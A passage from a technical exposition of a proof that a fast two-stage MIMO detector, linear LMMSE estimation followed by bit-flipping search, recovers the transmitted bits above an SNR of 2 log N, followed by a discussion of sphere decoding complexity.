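Part (b) is about ML detection, but the same limit applies to any detector, however much computing it uses. Papailiopoulos derives this from a standard argument about averages. When all words are equally likely, ML detection has the best chance of getting the whole word right, and below the threshold even that chance tends to zero. So every detector's success probability, averaged over all words, tends to zero as well. Its success on its worst word cannot exceed its average, which gives

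$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\ \inf_{0<\rho\le\rho_0}\ \inf_{\delta}\ \sup_{x^*\in\{\pm1\}^N}\ \mathbb{P}\{\delta(H,y,\rho)\neq x^*\} = 1.$$

Here δ ranges over all detectors, including randomized ones. Statisticians call the quantity inside the limit a *minimax* risk, since it is the smallest failure probability any detector can guarantee against the least favourable word.

The statement has to cover the worst case over words, because a detector that ignores the measurements and always returns all +1s is right whenever the transmitter sends that word, at any SNR, and wrong on all the others. The argument also depends on every word being a possible message. An error-correcting code permits only some words, usually chosen so that no two differ in only one bit, and coded transmission can work at much lower SNRs.

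Below the threshold, ML detection can still get all but a few bits right. With a million bits at ρ = 20, or 13 decibels, the SNR is 1.4 decibels below 2 log N. The one-bit calculation predicts about four neighbours that fit the received signal better than the transmitted bits do. If these arise independently, the chance of having none is about 2 per cent. ML detection would therefore nearly always get the block wrong, typically by around four bits in a million.

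## Why the linear estimate gets nearly every bit right

To prove that the fast detector works at 2 log N, Papailiopoulos must first show that stage 1 leaves few enough wrong bits for stage 2 to correct. The target is at most N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, rounded up, with probability tending to one. The proof bounds the total squared error of the linear estimate b, rather than following individual bits, and uses that bound to limit the number of wrong signs.

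### From wrong signs to squared error

If the true bit is +1 and rounding gets it wrong, the matching entry of b was negative, so it was more than 1 away from the truth. If the true bit is −1, a wrong entry was zero or positive, and so at least 1 away. Every wrong bit therefore adds at least 1 to the squared error:

$$\text{number of wrong bits}\ \le\ \|b-x^*\|^2.$$

In the two-bit example, b was (−0.02, 1.34) and the transmitted word was (1, 1). The squared error is 1.02² + 0.34², or about 1.16, and one bit is wrong. The inequality can be very loose, because bits that round correctly also add to the squared error. For example, an entry of 0.1 for a true +1 has the right sign but adds 0.81.

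### The squared error as a trace

Substituting the model for y into the LMMSE formula gives the error exactly:

$$b-x^*=-Bx^*+\sqrt{\rho/N}\;BH^{\mathsf T}w,\qquad B=\left(I+\frac{\rho}{N}H^{\mathsf T}H\right)^{-1}.$$

The term −Bx* is the signal that the estimate loses because of the extra N/ρ on the diagonal, and the other term is the noise that remains in the estimate. In a direction where H multiplies squared lengths by λ, B multiplies the signal by 1/(1 + ρλ/N), which is the fraction lost.

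Now hold H fixed and average over the noise. The cross term between signal and noise averages to zero, because the noise has mean zero. The noise term has covariance (ρ/N)BHᵀHB. Since (ρ/N)HᵀH is B⁻¹ − I, this simplifies to B − B². The average squared error is then

$$x^{*\mathsf T}B^2x^*+\operatorname{tr}(B)-\operatorname{tr}(B^2),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

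The first term depends on how much of x* lies in directions that H barely stretches. Averaging over the channel removes this dependence. Rotating the inputs of a Gaussian matrix leaves its distribution unchanged, so the average of B² cannot favour any direction and must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The multiple is E tr(B²)/N, and x* has squared length N, so the first term averages to E tr(B²). It cancels the −tr(B²) from the noise, which leaves

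$$\mathbb{E}\,\|b-x^*\|^2=\mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}(B).$$

The two-bit channel shows why it matters to average over channels as well as noise. There, tr(B) is 1 and tr(B²) is 0.6. Averaged over the noise alone, the squared error is 0.6 when the transmitter sends (1, 1) and 1.4 when it sends (1, −1), so the two errors fall on either side of tr(B). When the error is also averaged over all Gaussian channels, it is the same for every word.

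### Why one row has to come out

The remaining step is to show that the average trace is small compared with N. Raising ρ can only shrink B, so a bound at ρ = 2 log N also covers every higher SNR, and we use ρ = 2 log N from here on.

Write rᵢ for row i of H, which holds the channel coefficients for measurement i. Then B⁻¹ is I plus the sum of (ρ/N)rᵢᵀrᵢ over all rows. Multiplying by B and taking the trace gives

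$$N=\operatorname{tr}(B)+\frac{\rho}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_iBr_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

At N = 1,000, tr(B) is about 235. If a Gaussian row r is independent of a matrix M, the average of rMrᵀ is tr(M). But B depends on rᵢ, so we can't replace rᵢBrᵢᵀ by tr(B). Measurement i reduces the error in the direction of rᵢ, which makes B unusually small in that direction. Ignoring this dependence would give tr(B) = N/(1 + ρ), which is about 67.

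Papailiopoulos therefore takes row i out. Let B₋ᵢ be the matrix built from the other N − 1 rows, which is independent of rᵢ, and let

$$q_i=\frac{\rho}{N}\,r_iB_{-i}r_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the change in an inverse when one such row term goes back in, shows that (ρ/N)rᵢBrᵢᵀ equals qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ). Putting this into the equation for N gives an identity that holds for every channel:

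$$\operatorname{tr}(B)=\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{1}{1+q_i}.$$

Independence now makes it reasonable to replace qᵢ by (ρ/N)tr(B₋ᵢ). Removing a row raises the trace by at most 1, so tr(B) will do almost as well. Writing m for tr(B)/N, the identity becomes

$$m\approx\frac{1}{1+\rho m}.$$

This is a quadratic equation in m, and its positive solution is close to 1/√ρ when ρ is large. With ρ = 2 log N, the trace should be of order N/√(log N), which is much larger than the order N/log N that the shortcut would have given.

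### Making the estimate rigorous

Let T be the average of tr(B). All rows have the same distribution, so T/N is the average of 1/(1 + q₁), and T can be large only if q₁ is often small. The proof rules out two ways this could happen.

One possibility is that B₋₁ has an unusually small trace. Its mean trace is at least T, because removing a row never lowers the trace. Replacing any one of the remaining rows changes the trace by at most 2, at most 1 for removing the old row and at most 1 for adding the new one. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that a function of many independent inputs falls far below its mean when changing any one input has only a small effect. Here it shows that the trace of B₋₁ is below T/2 with probability at most e^(−T²/(8N)).

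The quantity r₁B₋₁r₁ᵀ can also be small when B₋₁ has a normal trace, if row 1 happens to point in directions where B₋₁ is small. This quantity is a weighted sum of squared Gaussians with mean tr(B₋₁). If that trace is at least T/2, then by a standard tail bound, the chance that the sum falls below half its mean is at most e^(−T/32).

If neither happens, q₁ is at least (ρ/N)(T/4), or T log N/(2N). If one does, 1/(1 + q₁) is still at most 1. Together these give

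$$\frac{T}{N}\le\frac{1}{1+T\log N/(2N)}+e^{-T^2/(8N)}+e^{-T/32}.$$

There are two cases. If T is at most 4√(N log N), it is already below 2N/√(log N) for large N. If T is larger, each exponential is at most 1/N² for large N. Dropping the 1 from the denominator and multiplying through by NT then gives T² ≤ 2N²/log N + 2. In both cases,

$$\mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}(B)\le\frac{2N}{\sqrt{\log N}}.$$

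The constant in the formula is loose. At N = 1,000 the formula gives 761, more than three times the self-consistent estimate. This doesn't affect the theorem, which depends only on the rate of growth.

Markov's inequality turns this average into a statement about nearly every transmission. It says that the probability of a nonnegative quantity exceeding some level is at most its mean divided by that level. The squared error has a mean of at most 2N/√(log N), so taking N/(log N)^(1/4) as the level gives

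$$\mathbb{P}\left\{\text{wrong bits}>\frac{N}{(\log N)^{1/4}}\right\}\le\frac{2}{(\log N)^{1/4}}.$$

The exponent 1/4 splits the available factor of √(log N) evenly between the number of errors and the failure probability. Both improve extremely slowly, and the bound on the probability is above 1 until N passes 8.9 million. The slow rate doesn't affect a statement about the limit, because the proof adds this failure probability to the final total only once and never multiplies it by the number of flips.

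### A sharper value from random-matrix theory

Boaz Nadler, whose comment Papailiopoulos acknowledges, pointed out that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the trace more precisely. This law from 1967 describes how the eigenvalues of HᵀH/N spread out when N is large. For a square matrix they fill the interval from 0 to 4 with density √((4 − x)/x)/(2π). Averaging 1/(1 + ρx) over that density gives, for any fixed ρ,

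$$\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}(B)\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{\sqrt{1+4\rho}-1}{2\rho}.$$

This is the positive solution of the self-consistent equation. The error falls only like 1/√ρ because the law's density grows without limit near zero, so a square channel has many directions that it barely stretches. Under this law, at N = 1,000 and ρ = 13.8, the estimate loses more than half of the signal in 17 per cent of directions, and those directions produce 57 per cent of the squared error.

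The proof can't use this limit directly, because the limit assumes ρ stays fixed as N grows. At ρ = 2 log N, the function 1/(1 + ρx) changes with N and depends more and more on eigenvalues close to zero. As Kafetzopoulos and Maltsev (2022) explain in *Local Marchenko-Pastur law at the hard edge of the Sample Covariance ensemble*, the classical law covers only intervals whose size does not depend on N. Removing one row at a time avoids the problem but gives a worse constant.

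Finer versions of the law hold near zero. *Local Marchenko-Pastur Law at the Hard Edge of Sample Covariance Matrices* (2012) proved one that is optimal up to logarithmic corrections, and Kafetzopoulos and Maltsev removed the corrections with a similar argument that leaves out one row or column. Their theorem is for matrices with complex entries, so it would need adapting to the real matrix H. Still, there is good reason to trust the formula at ρ = 2 log N, because the eigenvalues nearest zero are only about 1/N² apart, which is much smaller than the relevant scale, 1/ρ, which shrinks no faster than 1/log N.

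### How many bits are wrong after stage 1

At N = 1,000 and the threshold SNR, the Marchenko–Pastur formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.235 per bit, or 235 for the whole word. So at most about 235 bits are wrong on average, and probably far fewer, since correctly rounded bits also contribute to the squared error.

Alrashdi, Kammoun and colleagues studied the same real Gaussian model at fixed SNR in *Optimum M-PAM Transmission for Massive MIMO Systems with Channel Uncertainty* (2020). They found that each entry of the estimate behaves like a scaled-down copy of the true bit plus independent Gaussian noise. Here the scale is 1 − 0.235 = 0.765, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.424. The sign is wrong when the noise exceeds 1.80 standard deviations in the direction opposite to the true bit. This has a probability of 3.6 per cent, or about 36 wrong bits in 1,000.

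The figure of 36 is an estimate made by putting N = 1,000 into a large-system formula, and neither Alrashdi and colleagues nor Papailiopoulos reports it. The Gaussian assumption behind it is standard for linear detectors. Guo and Verdú's *Randomly Spread CDMA* describes the interference left in a linear detector's output as asymptotically Gaussian, and *On linear MMSE receivers in the presence of data-like multiuser interference* (2026) uses the same approximation when there are many interfering terms and none dominates. Alrashdi and colleagues also found that simulations with 400 transmitting antennas matched their formulas, although they used 480 receiving antennas and a channel estimated from pilots.

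The same calculation for other sizes, always at ρ = 2 log N, gives:

| N | Mean squared error per bit | Share of bits wrong | Number of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.29 | 6.0% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.235 | 3.6% | 36 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 2.5% | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 1.4% | 14,000 |

### Why linear estimation cannot finish the job

The share of wrong bits falls as N grows, but much more slowly than exact recovery requires, so the number of wrong bits rises. In the Gaussian approximation, each bit has an effective SNR of ρm after the linear stage, which is roughly √ρ. At N = 1,000, the effective SNR is 3.25, whereas it would be 13.8 without interference.

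Alrashdi and colleagues proved that, of all the amounts a receiver could add to the diagonal, the LMMSE choice gives both the lowest squared error and the lowest share of wrong symbols in the large-system limit. Their formula for the squared error is the same for any symbols with mean square 1, so restricting each unknown to +1 or −1 doesn't lower the linear stage's squared error.

With enough transmit power, the linear estimate would eventually recover every bit, but it would need far more than the threshold. By the self-consistent equation, the effective SNR after linear estimation reaches 2 log N when ρ = 2 log N × (2 log N + 1). At N = 1,000, that is about 205, nearly 15 times the threshold, or 11.7 decibels above it.

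## Why bit flipping then reaches the transmitted word

With probability tending to one, stage 1 leaves at most N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, and stage 2 has to correct all of them. Proving that it does is hard because the search's path depends on the same channel and noise that determine the costs. Noise that gives a wrong word an unusually low cost also makes the search more likely to move towards that word.

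At N = 10,000 and the threshold SNR, a one-bit neighbour picked in advance fits the received signal better than the transmitted word about 9 times in a million, but the best-fitting of all 10,000 neighbours does so about 9 times in a hundred. So a probability calculated for a fixed word does not apply to a word that an algorithm has selected for its fit. *Asymptotic Analysis of the Performance of LAS Algorithm for Large-MIMO Detection* (Mohammed, Chockalingam and Rajan, 2008) proves a result for a fixed word and then applies it to the word that the search returns, which leaves a gap in the proof.

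Papailiopoulos closes this gap by proving the same bounds for every word near the transmitted one at once. The bounds then hold for whichever words the search visits, however it chose them. This requires a union bound over an enormous number of words, so the chance that a bound fails for any one word must be small enough that the sum over all of them tends to zero.

The *controlled ball* is the set of words with at most 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, four times as many as stage 1 may leave.

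### Two identities for a set of wrong bits

Take the transmitted word to be all +1s, as before, and write hᵢ for column i of H. The *error set* S of a word x is the set of positions where x is wrong, and k is the number of positions in it. Let h_S be the sum of the columns in S. Each wrong bit adds 2√(ρ/N) hᵢ to the residual, which at the transmitted word is just the noise w. The residual at x is therefore w + 2√(ρ/N) h_S, and subtracting the squared length of w gives the excess cost:

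$$f(x)-f(x^*)=4\left[\frac{\rho}{N}\|h_S\|^2+Z_S\right],\qquad Z_S=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\;w^{\mathsf T}h_S.$$

For k = 1 this is the formula for a one-bit neighbour. A sum of k independent Gaussian columns has a squared length of about Nk, so the wrong bits add a penalty of about 4ρk. For a given channel, the noise term Z_S is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of about √(ρk).

It isn't enough to show that every wrong word in the ball costs more than the transmitted word. A wrong word could still cost less than all its own neighbours, and the search would stop there. The proof also has to find a good flip. Correcting wrong bit i takes 2√(ρ/N) hᵢ out of the residual, so its gain is

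$$\Delta_i(x)=4\left[\frac{\rho}{N}\left(2h_i^{\mathsf T}h_S-\|h_i\|^2\right)+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}}\;h_i^{\mathsf T}w\right].$$

Expansions like this are standard in work on likelihood-ascent search. *A Family of Likelihood Ascent Search Multiuser Detectors* (Sun, 2007) uses one to prove that the likelihood rises at every step that changes the word, but this does not show that the search ends at the transmitted word.

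Bounding each gain separately would be difficult, because hᵢᵀh_S depends on how column i overlaps with every other column in S. Some wrong bits may even have negative gains. Adding up the gains of all the wrong bits avoids this, because the overlaps hᵢᵀh_S add up to the squared length of h_S:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i(x)=4\left[\frac{\rho}{N}\left(2\|h_S\|^2-\sum_{i\in S}\|h_i\|^2\right)+Z_S\right].$$

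If this sum is at least ak, the average gain of the k wrong bits is at least a, so at least one of them has a gain of at least a. The detector flips the bit with the largest gain among all N bits, so its next flip lowers the cost by at least a, even if it flips a different bit.

Both formulas hold in the two-bit example from earlier. At the word (−1, −1) both bits are wrong, h_S is (2, 1) with squared length 5, and Z_S is 0.3. The excess cost is 4 × 5.3 = 21.20, which matches 24.58 − 3.38. The columns have squared lengths 1 and 2, so the summed gains are 4 × (10 − 3 + 0.3) = 29.20. This matches the sum of the separate gains, 9.20 for bit 1 and 20.00 for bit 2.

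If the columns were orthogonal, the squared length of h_S would equal the sum of the squared column lengths, and the two formulas would give the same number. On a large Gaussian channel both are close to 4(ρk + Z_S), so a noise term Z_S near −ρk brings both close to zero. For a fixed set, −ρk is about √(ρk) standard deviations below zero, so this event has probability about Q(√(ρk)). The proof must rule it out for every error set in the ball, and the difficulty depends on how many sets there are of each size.

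### Far from the truth, rough bounds are enough

There are at most (eN/k)^k error sets of size k, so each wrong bit contributes a factor of at most eN/k to the count. Papailiopoulos treats large and small sets separately because this factor differs so much between them. The *outer region* contains the words with more than N/(log N)³ wrong bits, up to the edge of the ball. There N/k is less than (log N)³, and the logarithm of the number of sets is at most

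$$k\,(1+3\log\log N).$$

The Gaussian tail has an exponent of order k log N. Since log log N is negligible compared with log N for large N, the proof still holds after losing a large constant factor in the exponent.

The length of h_S comes first. For a fixed set, ‖h_S‖²/k is the sum of the squares of N independent standard Gaussians, so its mean is N. It lies outside the range from 3N/4 to 5N/4 with probability at most 2e^(−N/128). The logarithm of the number of sets in the whole ball is of order N log log N/(log N)^(1/4), which grows more slowly than N. The union bound therefore tends to zero, and with probability tending to one every error set in the ball satisfies

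$$\tfrac34 Nk\le\|h_S\|^2\le\tfrac54 Nk.$$

A single column is a set with k = 1, so this also limits each ‖hᵢ‖² to 5N/4.

Now hold such a channel fixed and let only the noise vary. The variance of Z_S is at most 5ρk/4, and the proof requires |Z_S| to be at most ρk/8. At ρ = 2 log N, a fixed set breaks this limit with probability at most 2e^(−k log N/80). Multiplying by the number of sets of size k gives at most

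$$2\exp\left\{k\left(1+3\log\log N-\frac{\log N}{80}\right)\right\}.$$

For large N the bracket is negative, and k is at least N/(log N)³, so even the sum over all sizes is tiny. The limit ρk/8 grows in proportion to ρ while Z_S grows only like √ρ, so a draw of channel and noise that meets the requirement at an SNR of 2 log N also meets it at every higher SNR.

The least favourable values allowed by these limits give

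$$\tfrac52\rho k=4\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac18\right)\rho k\ \le\ f(x)-f(x^*)\ \le\ 4\left(\tfrac54+\tfrac18\right)\rho k=\tfrac{11}{2}\rho k$$

and

$$\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i(x)\ \ge\ 4\left(2\cdot\tfrac34-\tfrac54-\tfrac18\right)\rho k=\tfrac12\rho k.$$

So at every word in the outer region, some wrong bit has a gain of at least ρ/2. This is an eighth of the typical gain of about 4ρ, but the stopping rule requires a gain of only 1/N to continue.

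The proof uses convenient constants, and with them the bracket in the union bound is negative only once N has more than 800 digits. This doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns the limit of large N, but these inequalities prove nothing about antenna arrays of practical size.

### Near the truth, the count and the tail cancel

The *inner region* contains the words with between 1 and N/(log N)³ wrong bits. The rough noise bound is too weak here. For k = 1 there are N sets, one for each position of the wrong bit, and the bound on each set's failure probability is only about 2N^(−1/80), so the bounds add up to about 2N^(79/80). In the outer region, each wrong bit contributed only a power of log N to the number of sets. The proof therefore needs a noise bound almost as strong as the Gaussian tail allows.

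To see how much is available, set ρ = c log N and suppose for the moment that ‖h_S‖² is exactly Nk. The noise cancels the penalty for a fixed set with probability

$$Q\left(\sqrt{ck\log N}\right)\approx\frac{N^{-ck/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi ck\log N}}.$$

There are about N^k/k! sets of size k when k is small compared with √N, and never more than that. The expected number of words with k wrong bits that fit better than the transmitted word is therefore about

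$$\frac{N^{k(1-c/2)}}{k!\,\sqrt{2\pi ck\log N}}.$$

At c = 2, the N^k from the count and the N^(−k) from the tail cancel for every k, leaving 1/(k!√(4πk log N)). The factorial keeps the sum over k finite, and the square root of log N makes it tend to zero as N grows. At N = 10,000 the sum is 0.14, of which single errors contribute 0.09. Including the larger error sets, which the one-bit calculation left out, therefore gives the same threshold.

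With c = 1.9 the cancellation is incomplete and a factor of N^(0.05k) survives. The formula then gives these expected numbers of better words:

| Wrong bits | N = 10⁴, c = 2 | N = 10⁴, c = 1.9 | N = 10⁴⁰, c = 2 | N = 10⁴⁰, c = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 107 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 2,900 |

At N = 10,000, the difference between c = 2 and c = 1.9 is hardly noticeable. At c = 1.9, the expected number of better one-bit neighbours passes one only near N = 10²⁹, and then grows without limit. No proof could extend the detector's guarantee to 1.9 log N, because ML detection itself fails there for large N.

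### Why the errors in the bounds must shrink

The calculation assumed that ‖h_S‖² is exactly Nk. If the proof established only that it is at most 1.25Nk, as in the outer region, the variance of the noise term could be 25 per cent larger. The tail would then be N^(−0.8k) instead of N^(−k), leaving a factor of N^(0.2k), just as if the constant 2 had been 1.6. Any fixed percentage error, however small, leaves a factor that grows with N, so the permitted error has to shrink as N grows.

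Papailiopoulos sets the relative error to

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{(\log N)^{5/4}}$$

and proves that, with probability tending to one, every error set in the inner region satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)Nk\le\|h_S\|^2\le(1+\varepsilon)Nk,\qquad |Z_S|\le(1-4\varepsilon)\rho k.$$

The limit on the noise is just short of the ρk that would cancel the whole penalty.

The exponent b in ε = (log N)^(−b) must meet two conditions. A fixed set misses the length requirement with probability at most 2e^(−Nε²/8), so a smaller ε makes failure more likely. For the union bound to work, this probability must be small enough to offset the number of sets, whose logarithm is of order N log log N/(log N)³. This holds when b is below 3/2. The noise calculation requires b to be at least 1, because an error of ε in the exponent multiplies the number of better words by a factor like N^(εk), and k! can absorb that factor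 only if it is at most a constant raised to the power k. Any b with 1 ≤ b < 3/2 works, and the proof uses the midpoint, 5/4.

The same trade-off determines where the inner region ends. The full ball contains too many sets for such precise control of the lengths. With ε as above, the inner region is small enough if it ends at N/(log N)^a for any a above 5/2, and Papailiopoulos picks a = 3 for simplicity.

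With these choices, the permitted noise is at least √(2k log N (1 − 9ε)) standard deviations from zero when ρ = 2 log N. The 9 collects two losses of 4ε from squaring (1 − 4ε) and one of ε from the variance. For large N, the tail bound for one set times the number of sets of size k is at most

$$\frac{N^k}{k!}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{k\log N}}\,N^{-k(1-9\varepsilon)}=\frac{2}{k!\sqrt{k\log N}}\;e^{9k/(\log N)^{1/4}}.$$

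The leading powers of N have cancelled, as in the rough calculation. The remaining exponential is at most 2^k once N is large enough. Since the sum of 2^k/(k!√k) over all k is finite, the total failure probability is at most a constant divided by √(log N). This is the only step in the proof that needs the full constant 2 in the SNR of 2 log N. As in the outer region, success at this SNR carries over to every higher SNR.

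Putting the limits into the two identities gives

$$f(x)-f(x^*)\ \ge\ 4\left[(1-\varepsilon)-(1-4\varepsilon)\right]\rho k=12\,\varepsilon\rho k$$

and

$$\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i(x)\ \ge\ 4\left[2(1-\varepsilon)-(1+\varepsilon)-(1-4\varepsilon)\right]\rho k=4\,\varepsilon\rho k.$$

The excess cost is also at most 8ρk, because the noise can at most roughly double the penalty. Some wrong bit therefore has a gain of at least 4ερ, which is 8/(log N)^(1/4) at the threshold SNR. This guaranteed gain tends to zero because under these bounds the noise can cancel nearly all of the penalty. However, it shrinks far more slowly than the 1/N in the stopping rule.

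Together, the two regions cover every wrong word in the ball, and at each one there is a flip the detector will accept, so the ball contains no false stopping points. *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm* (2017) proves a comparable theorem for recovering a vector with few nonzero entries from noisy linear measurements. With enough measurements, the objective in that problem has no non-trivial local minima anywhere, so a local search can start from any sufficiently sparse vector. But the required number of measurements includes an unspecified constant, so that kind of argument cannot be used to tell 2 log N from 4 log N. The MIMO proof gets the constant right but excludes false stopping points only inside the ball. The search therefore has to start there, which stage 1 ensures, and stay there.

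### Why the search cannot leave the ball

The rest of the argument involves no probability. It applies to any channel and noise for which stage 1 succeeds and all the bounds above hold.

The search starts with at most N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, and each adds at most 8ρ to the excess cost, so the starting excess cost is at most 8ρN/(log N)^(1/4). A word on the boundary of the ball has 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits. The boundary belongs to the outer region, where each wrong bit adds at least 5ρ/2, so every boundary word has an excess cost of at least 10ρN/(log N)^(1/4).

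Each flip changes the number of wrong bits by exactly one, so the search would have to land on the ball's boundary before leaving it. But every flip lowers the cost, so a path that starts at level 8 or below can never reach a word at level 10. Rounding the numbers of bits up to whole numbers shifts the two levels slightly, but for large N the gap between them is too wide for this to matter.

The ball is four times as wide as the starting distance because of the barrier. Any factor above 3.2 would put the boundary above level 8, and 4 is the next whole number.

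### The number of errors can rise on the way

The argument relies on the cost because the number of wrong bits can rise when the detector flips a bit that was already right. A channel with three bits shows this happening. Let

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0&1\\1&-2&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x^*=(1,1,1),$$

with no noise and ρ = 3/4, so that 4ρ/N = 1 and the cost of a word is simply ‖h_S‖². Suppose the search starts with bits 1 and 2 wrong. (Stage 1 would do better on this channel and get only bit 3 wrong.)

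| Wrong bits | Cost | Cost if bit 1 flips | Cost if bit 2 flips | Cost if bit 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | **3** |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 6 | **2** | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | **1** | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | **0** |
| none | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Correcting either wrong bit would lower the cost from 6 to 5. Flipping bit 3, which is already correct, would lower the cost to 3, so the detector flips it, leaving all three bits wrong. It then corrects bits 2, 1 and 3 in that order, lowering the cost to 2, then 1, then 0.

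Flipping bit 3 lowers the cost at first because its column partly cancels the combined effect of the two wrong bits. The summed-gain identity allows for this. It guarantees that correcting some wrong bit would lower the cost by a certain amount, and the detector makes a flip that lowers it at least as much.

Inside the controlled ball, the last flip always corrects a wrong bit. When only one wrong bit remains, the transmitted word is one flip away and has a lower cost than every other word in the ball. The detector stops when it reaches the transmitted word, because every flip from there would raise the cost.

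### How many flips it takes

The excess cost also limits the length of the path. It starts at no more than 8ρN/(log N)^(1/4) and stays positive at every wrong word in the ball. Each flip from a wrong word uses up at least 4ρ/(log N)^(5/4), the smaller of the two guaranteed gains when N is large. The number of flips before the search reaches the transmitted word is therefore at most about

$$\frac{8\rho N/(\log N)^{1/4}}{4\rho/(\log N)^{5/4}}=2N\log N.$$

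Papailiopoulos accounts for the rounding and gets a bound of 4N log N, which is still below the detector's cap. The bound does not depend on the SNR, which cancels out.

Real runs should take far fewer flips than the bound, which assumes that stage 1 leaves as many errors as the proof allows and that every flip gains only the guaranteed minimum. A typical correction gains about 4ρ. At N = 10,000, 2N log N is about 184,000 flips, or 18 per bit. Sun reported fewer than 0.81 flips per bit in every simulation of related searches for CDMA.

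The complete detector can fail only if stage 1 leaves too many errors or if one of the bounds on column lengths and noise does not hold. These events need not be independent, but the probability of failure is at most the sum of their probabilities, each of which tends to zero. For very large N, the largest term is 2/(log N)^(1/4), which comes from stage 1.

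## Sphere decoding and the cost of exact search

The fast detector usually returns the ML word above the threshold, but it cannot confirm that it has done so. *Sphere decoding* is guaranteed to find the ML word for any channel and any noise, without evaluating all 2^N candidates. Fincke and Pohst published the underlying search in 1985 for general lattice problems. Sphere decoding can be slow, and researchers have argued about its running time since 2001.

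### The search, one bit at a time

The receiver first rewrites the cost as a sum that it can build up bit by bit. Any square matrix H can be written as QR, where Q is orthogonal (multiplying by it changes no lengths) and R is upper triangular, with only zeros below the diagonal. With z = Qᵀy and a = √(ρ/N),

$$f(x)=\|z-aRx\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z_i-a\sum_{j=i}^{N}R_{ij}x_j\Big)^2.$$

The last term of the sum contains only bit N, the one before it only bits N − 1 and N, and so on. Once the receiver has fixed the last k bits, it can add up the last k terms, which give the *partial cost*. The search then runs as follows:

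1. Compute Q, R and z, which takes on the order of N³ operations, and choose a starting squared radius.
2. Fix bit N, then bit N − 1, and so on, trying the sign with the lower partial cost first.
3. If a partial cost exceeds the squared radius, drop that partial word and every word that extends it.
4. On reaching a complete word, store it and shrink the squared radius to its cost.
5. After dropping or storing a word, go back to the most recent untried sign. When none is left, return the stored word. If no word was inside the sphere, enlarge the radius and start again.

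Take three bits, with a = 1 and

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\0&2&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x^*=(1,1,1),\qquad z=(4.2,\ 3.3,\ -0.2).$$

Without noise z would have been (4, 3, 1), so the noise is mostly in the last entry. Starting from a squared radius of 12, the search produces this tree, with the partial cost beside each choice:

```
start
├─ x3 = −1    0.64
│  ├─ x2 = +1    5.93
│  │  ├─ x1 = +1   10.77   stored; squared radius becomes 10.77
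│  │  └─ x1 = −1   44.37   pruned
│  └─ x2 = −1   40.33   pruned, with both words below it
└─ x3 = +1    1.44
   ├─ x2 = +1    1.53
   │  ├─ x1 = +1    1.57   stored; squared radius becomes 1.57
   │  └─ x1 = −1   19.17   pruned
   └─ x2 = −1   19.93   pruned, with both words below it
```

The first complete word, (1, 1, −1), is wrong in bit 3. A receiver that stopped there would be using successive interference cancellation, which fixes each bit only once. *Sphere Decoding Revisited* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) identifies that method with Babai's nearest-plane algorithm from lattice theory. The sphere decoder goes back, tries the other sign of bit 3 and finds the transmitted word at a cost of 1.57. It computes the full cost of only four of the eight words.

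The answer is exact because every term in the sum is a square, so a partial cost can never fall as the receiver fixes more bits. Every word below a pruned branch therefore costs more than the squared radius at that moment. Once the decoder has stored a word, the squared radius is that word's cost, so pruning can never remove a better one. When the search ends, the decoder has ruled out all the other words, most without checking them individually.

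Exactness depends on the restart in step 5. *Infinity-Norm Sphere-Decoding* (Seethaler and Bölcskei, 2008) considers a decoder that instead declares an error if its sphere is empty. If the noise leaves the transmitted word outside the sphere with probability ε, this decoder fails with probability at least ε, however high the SNR.

### Why the radius has to grow

The squared distance between the received signal and the noiseless signal for the transmitted word is the squared length of the noise, which averages N. A sphere of fixed radius would therefore almost never contain the transmitted word when N is large. At N = 10,000, the squared radius must be about 10,330 for the sphere to contain it with 99 per cent probability.

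Shrinking the radius during the search doesn't avoid this. When ML detection succeeds, the best word is the transmitted one, so the radius can shrink only to the length of the noise. Seethaler and Bölcskei cite a proof that the average cost grows exponentially at fixed SNR even if the decoder knows the smallest usable radius from the start.

A squared radius near N prunes very little at first. After k bits, the partial cost contains only k of the N noise terms. Wrong bits add to it, but slowly. On a Gaussian channel, if d of the k fixed bits are wrong, the partial cost averages

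$$k\left(1+\frac{4\rho d}{N}\right).$$

At N = 10,000 and the threshold SNR, a partial word of 1,000 bits with half of them wrong has an average partial cost of about 4,700, less than half the squared radius. The decoder would keep it, along with most of the 2^1000 partial words of that length.

The triangular form makes the early decisions especially weak. Only the last equation contains bit N alone, and its signal energy is on average ρ/N, or 0.0018 here, against noise of variance 1. Most of that bit's energy is in equations that also contain undecided bits.

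### Two results about the average cost

Hassibi and Vikalo (2001), in *On the expected complexity of sphere decoding*, argued that receivers could run exact ML detection in real time. Earlier hardness results concerned the worst case, so they averaged the complexity over the channel and the noise. They found a closed formula for the average, evaluated it, and reported polynomial complexity over a wide range of noise levels, often below cubic. Vikalo and Hassibi (2005), in *On the sphere-decoding algorithm II. Generalizations, second-order statistics, and applications to communications*, extended the analysis to complex signals and reported roughly cubic complexity for many combinations of SNR, data rate and number of antennas.

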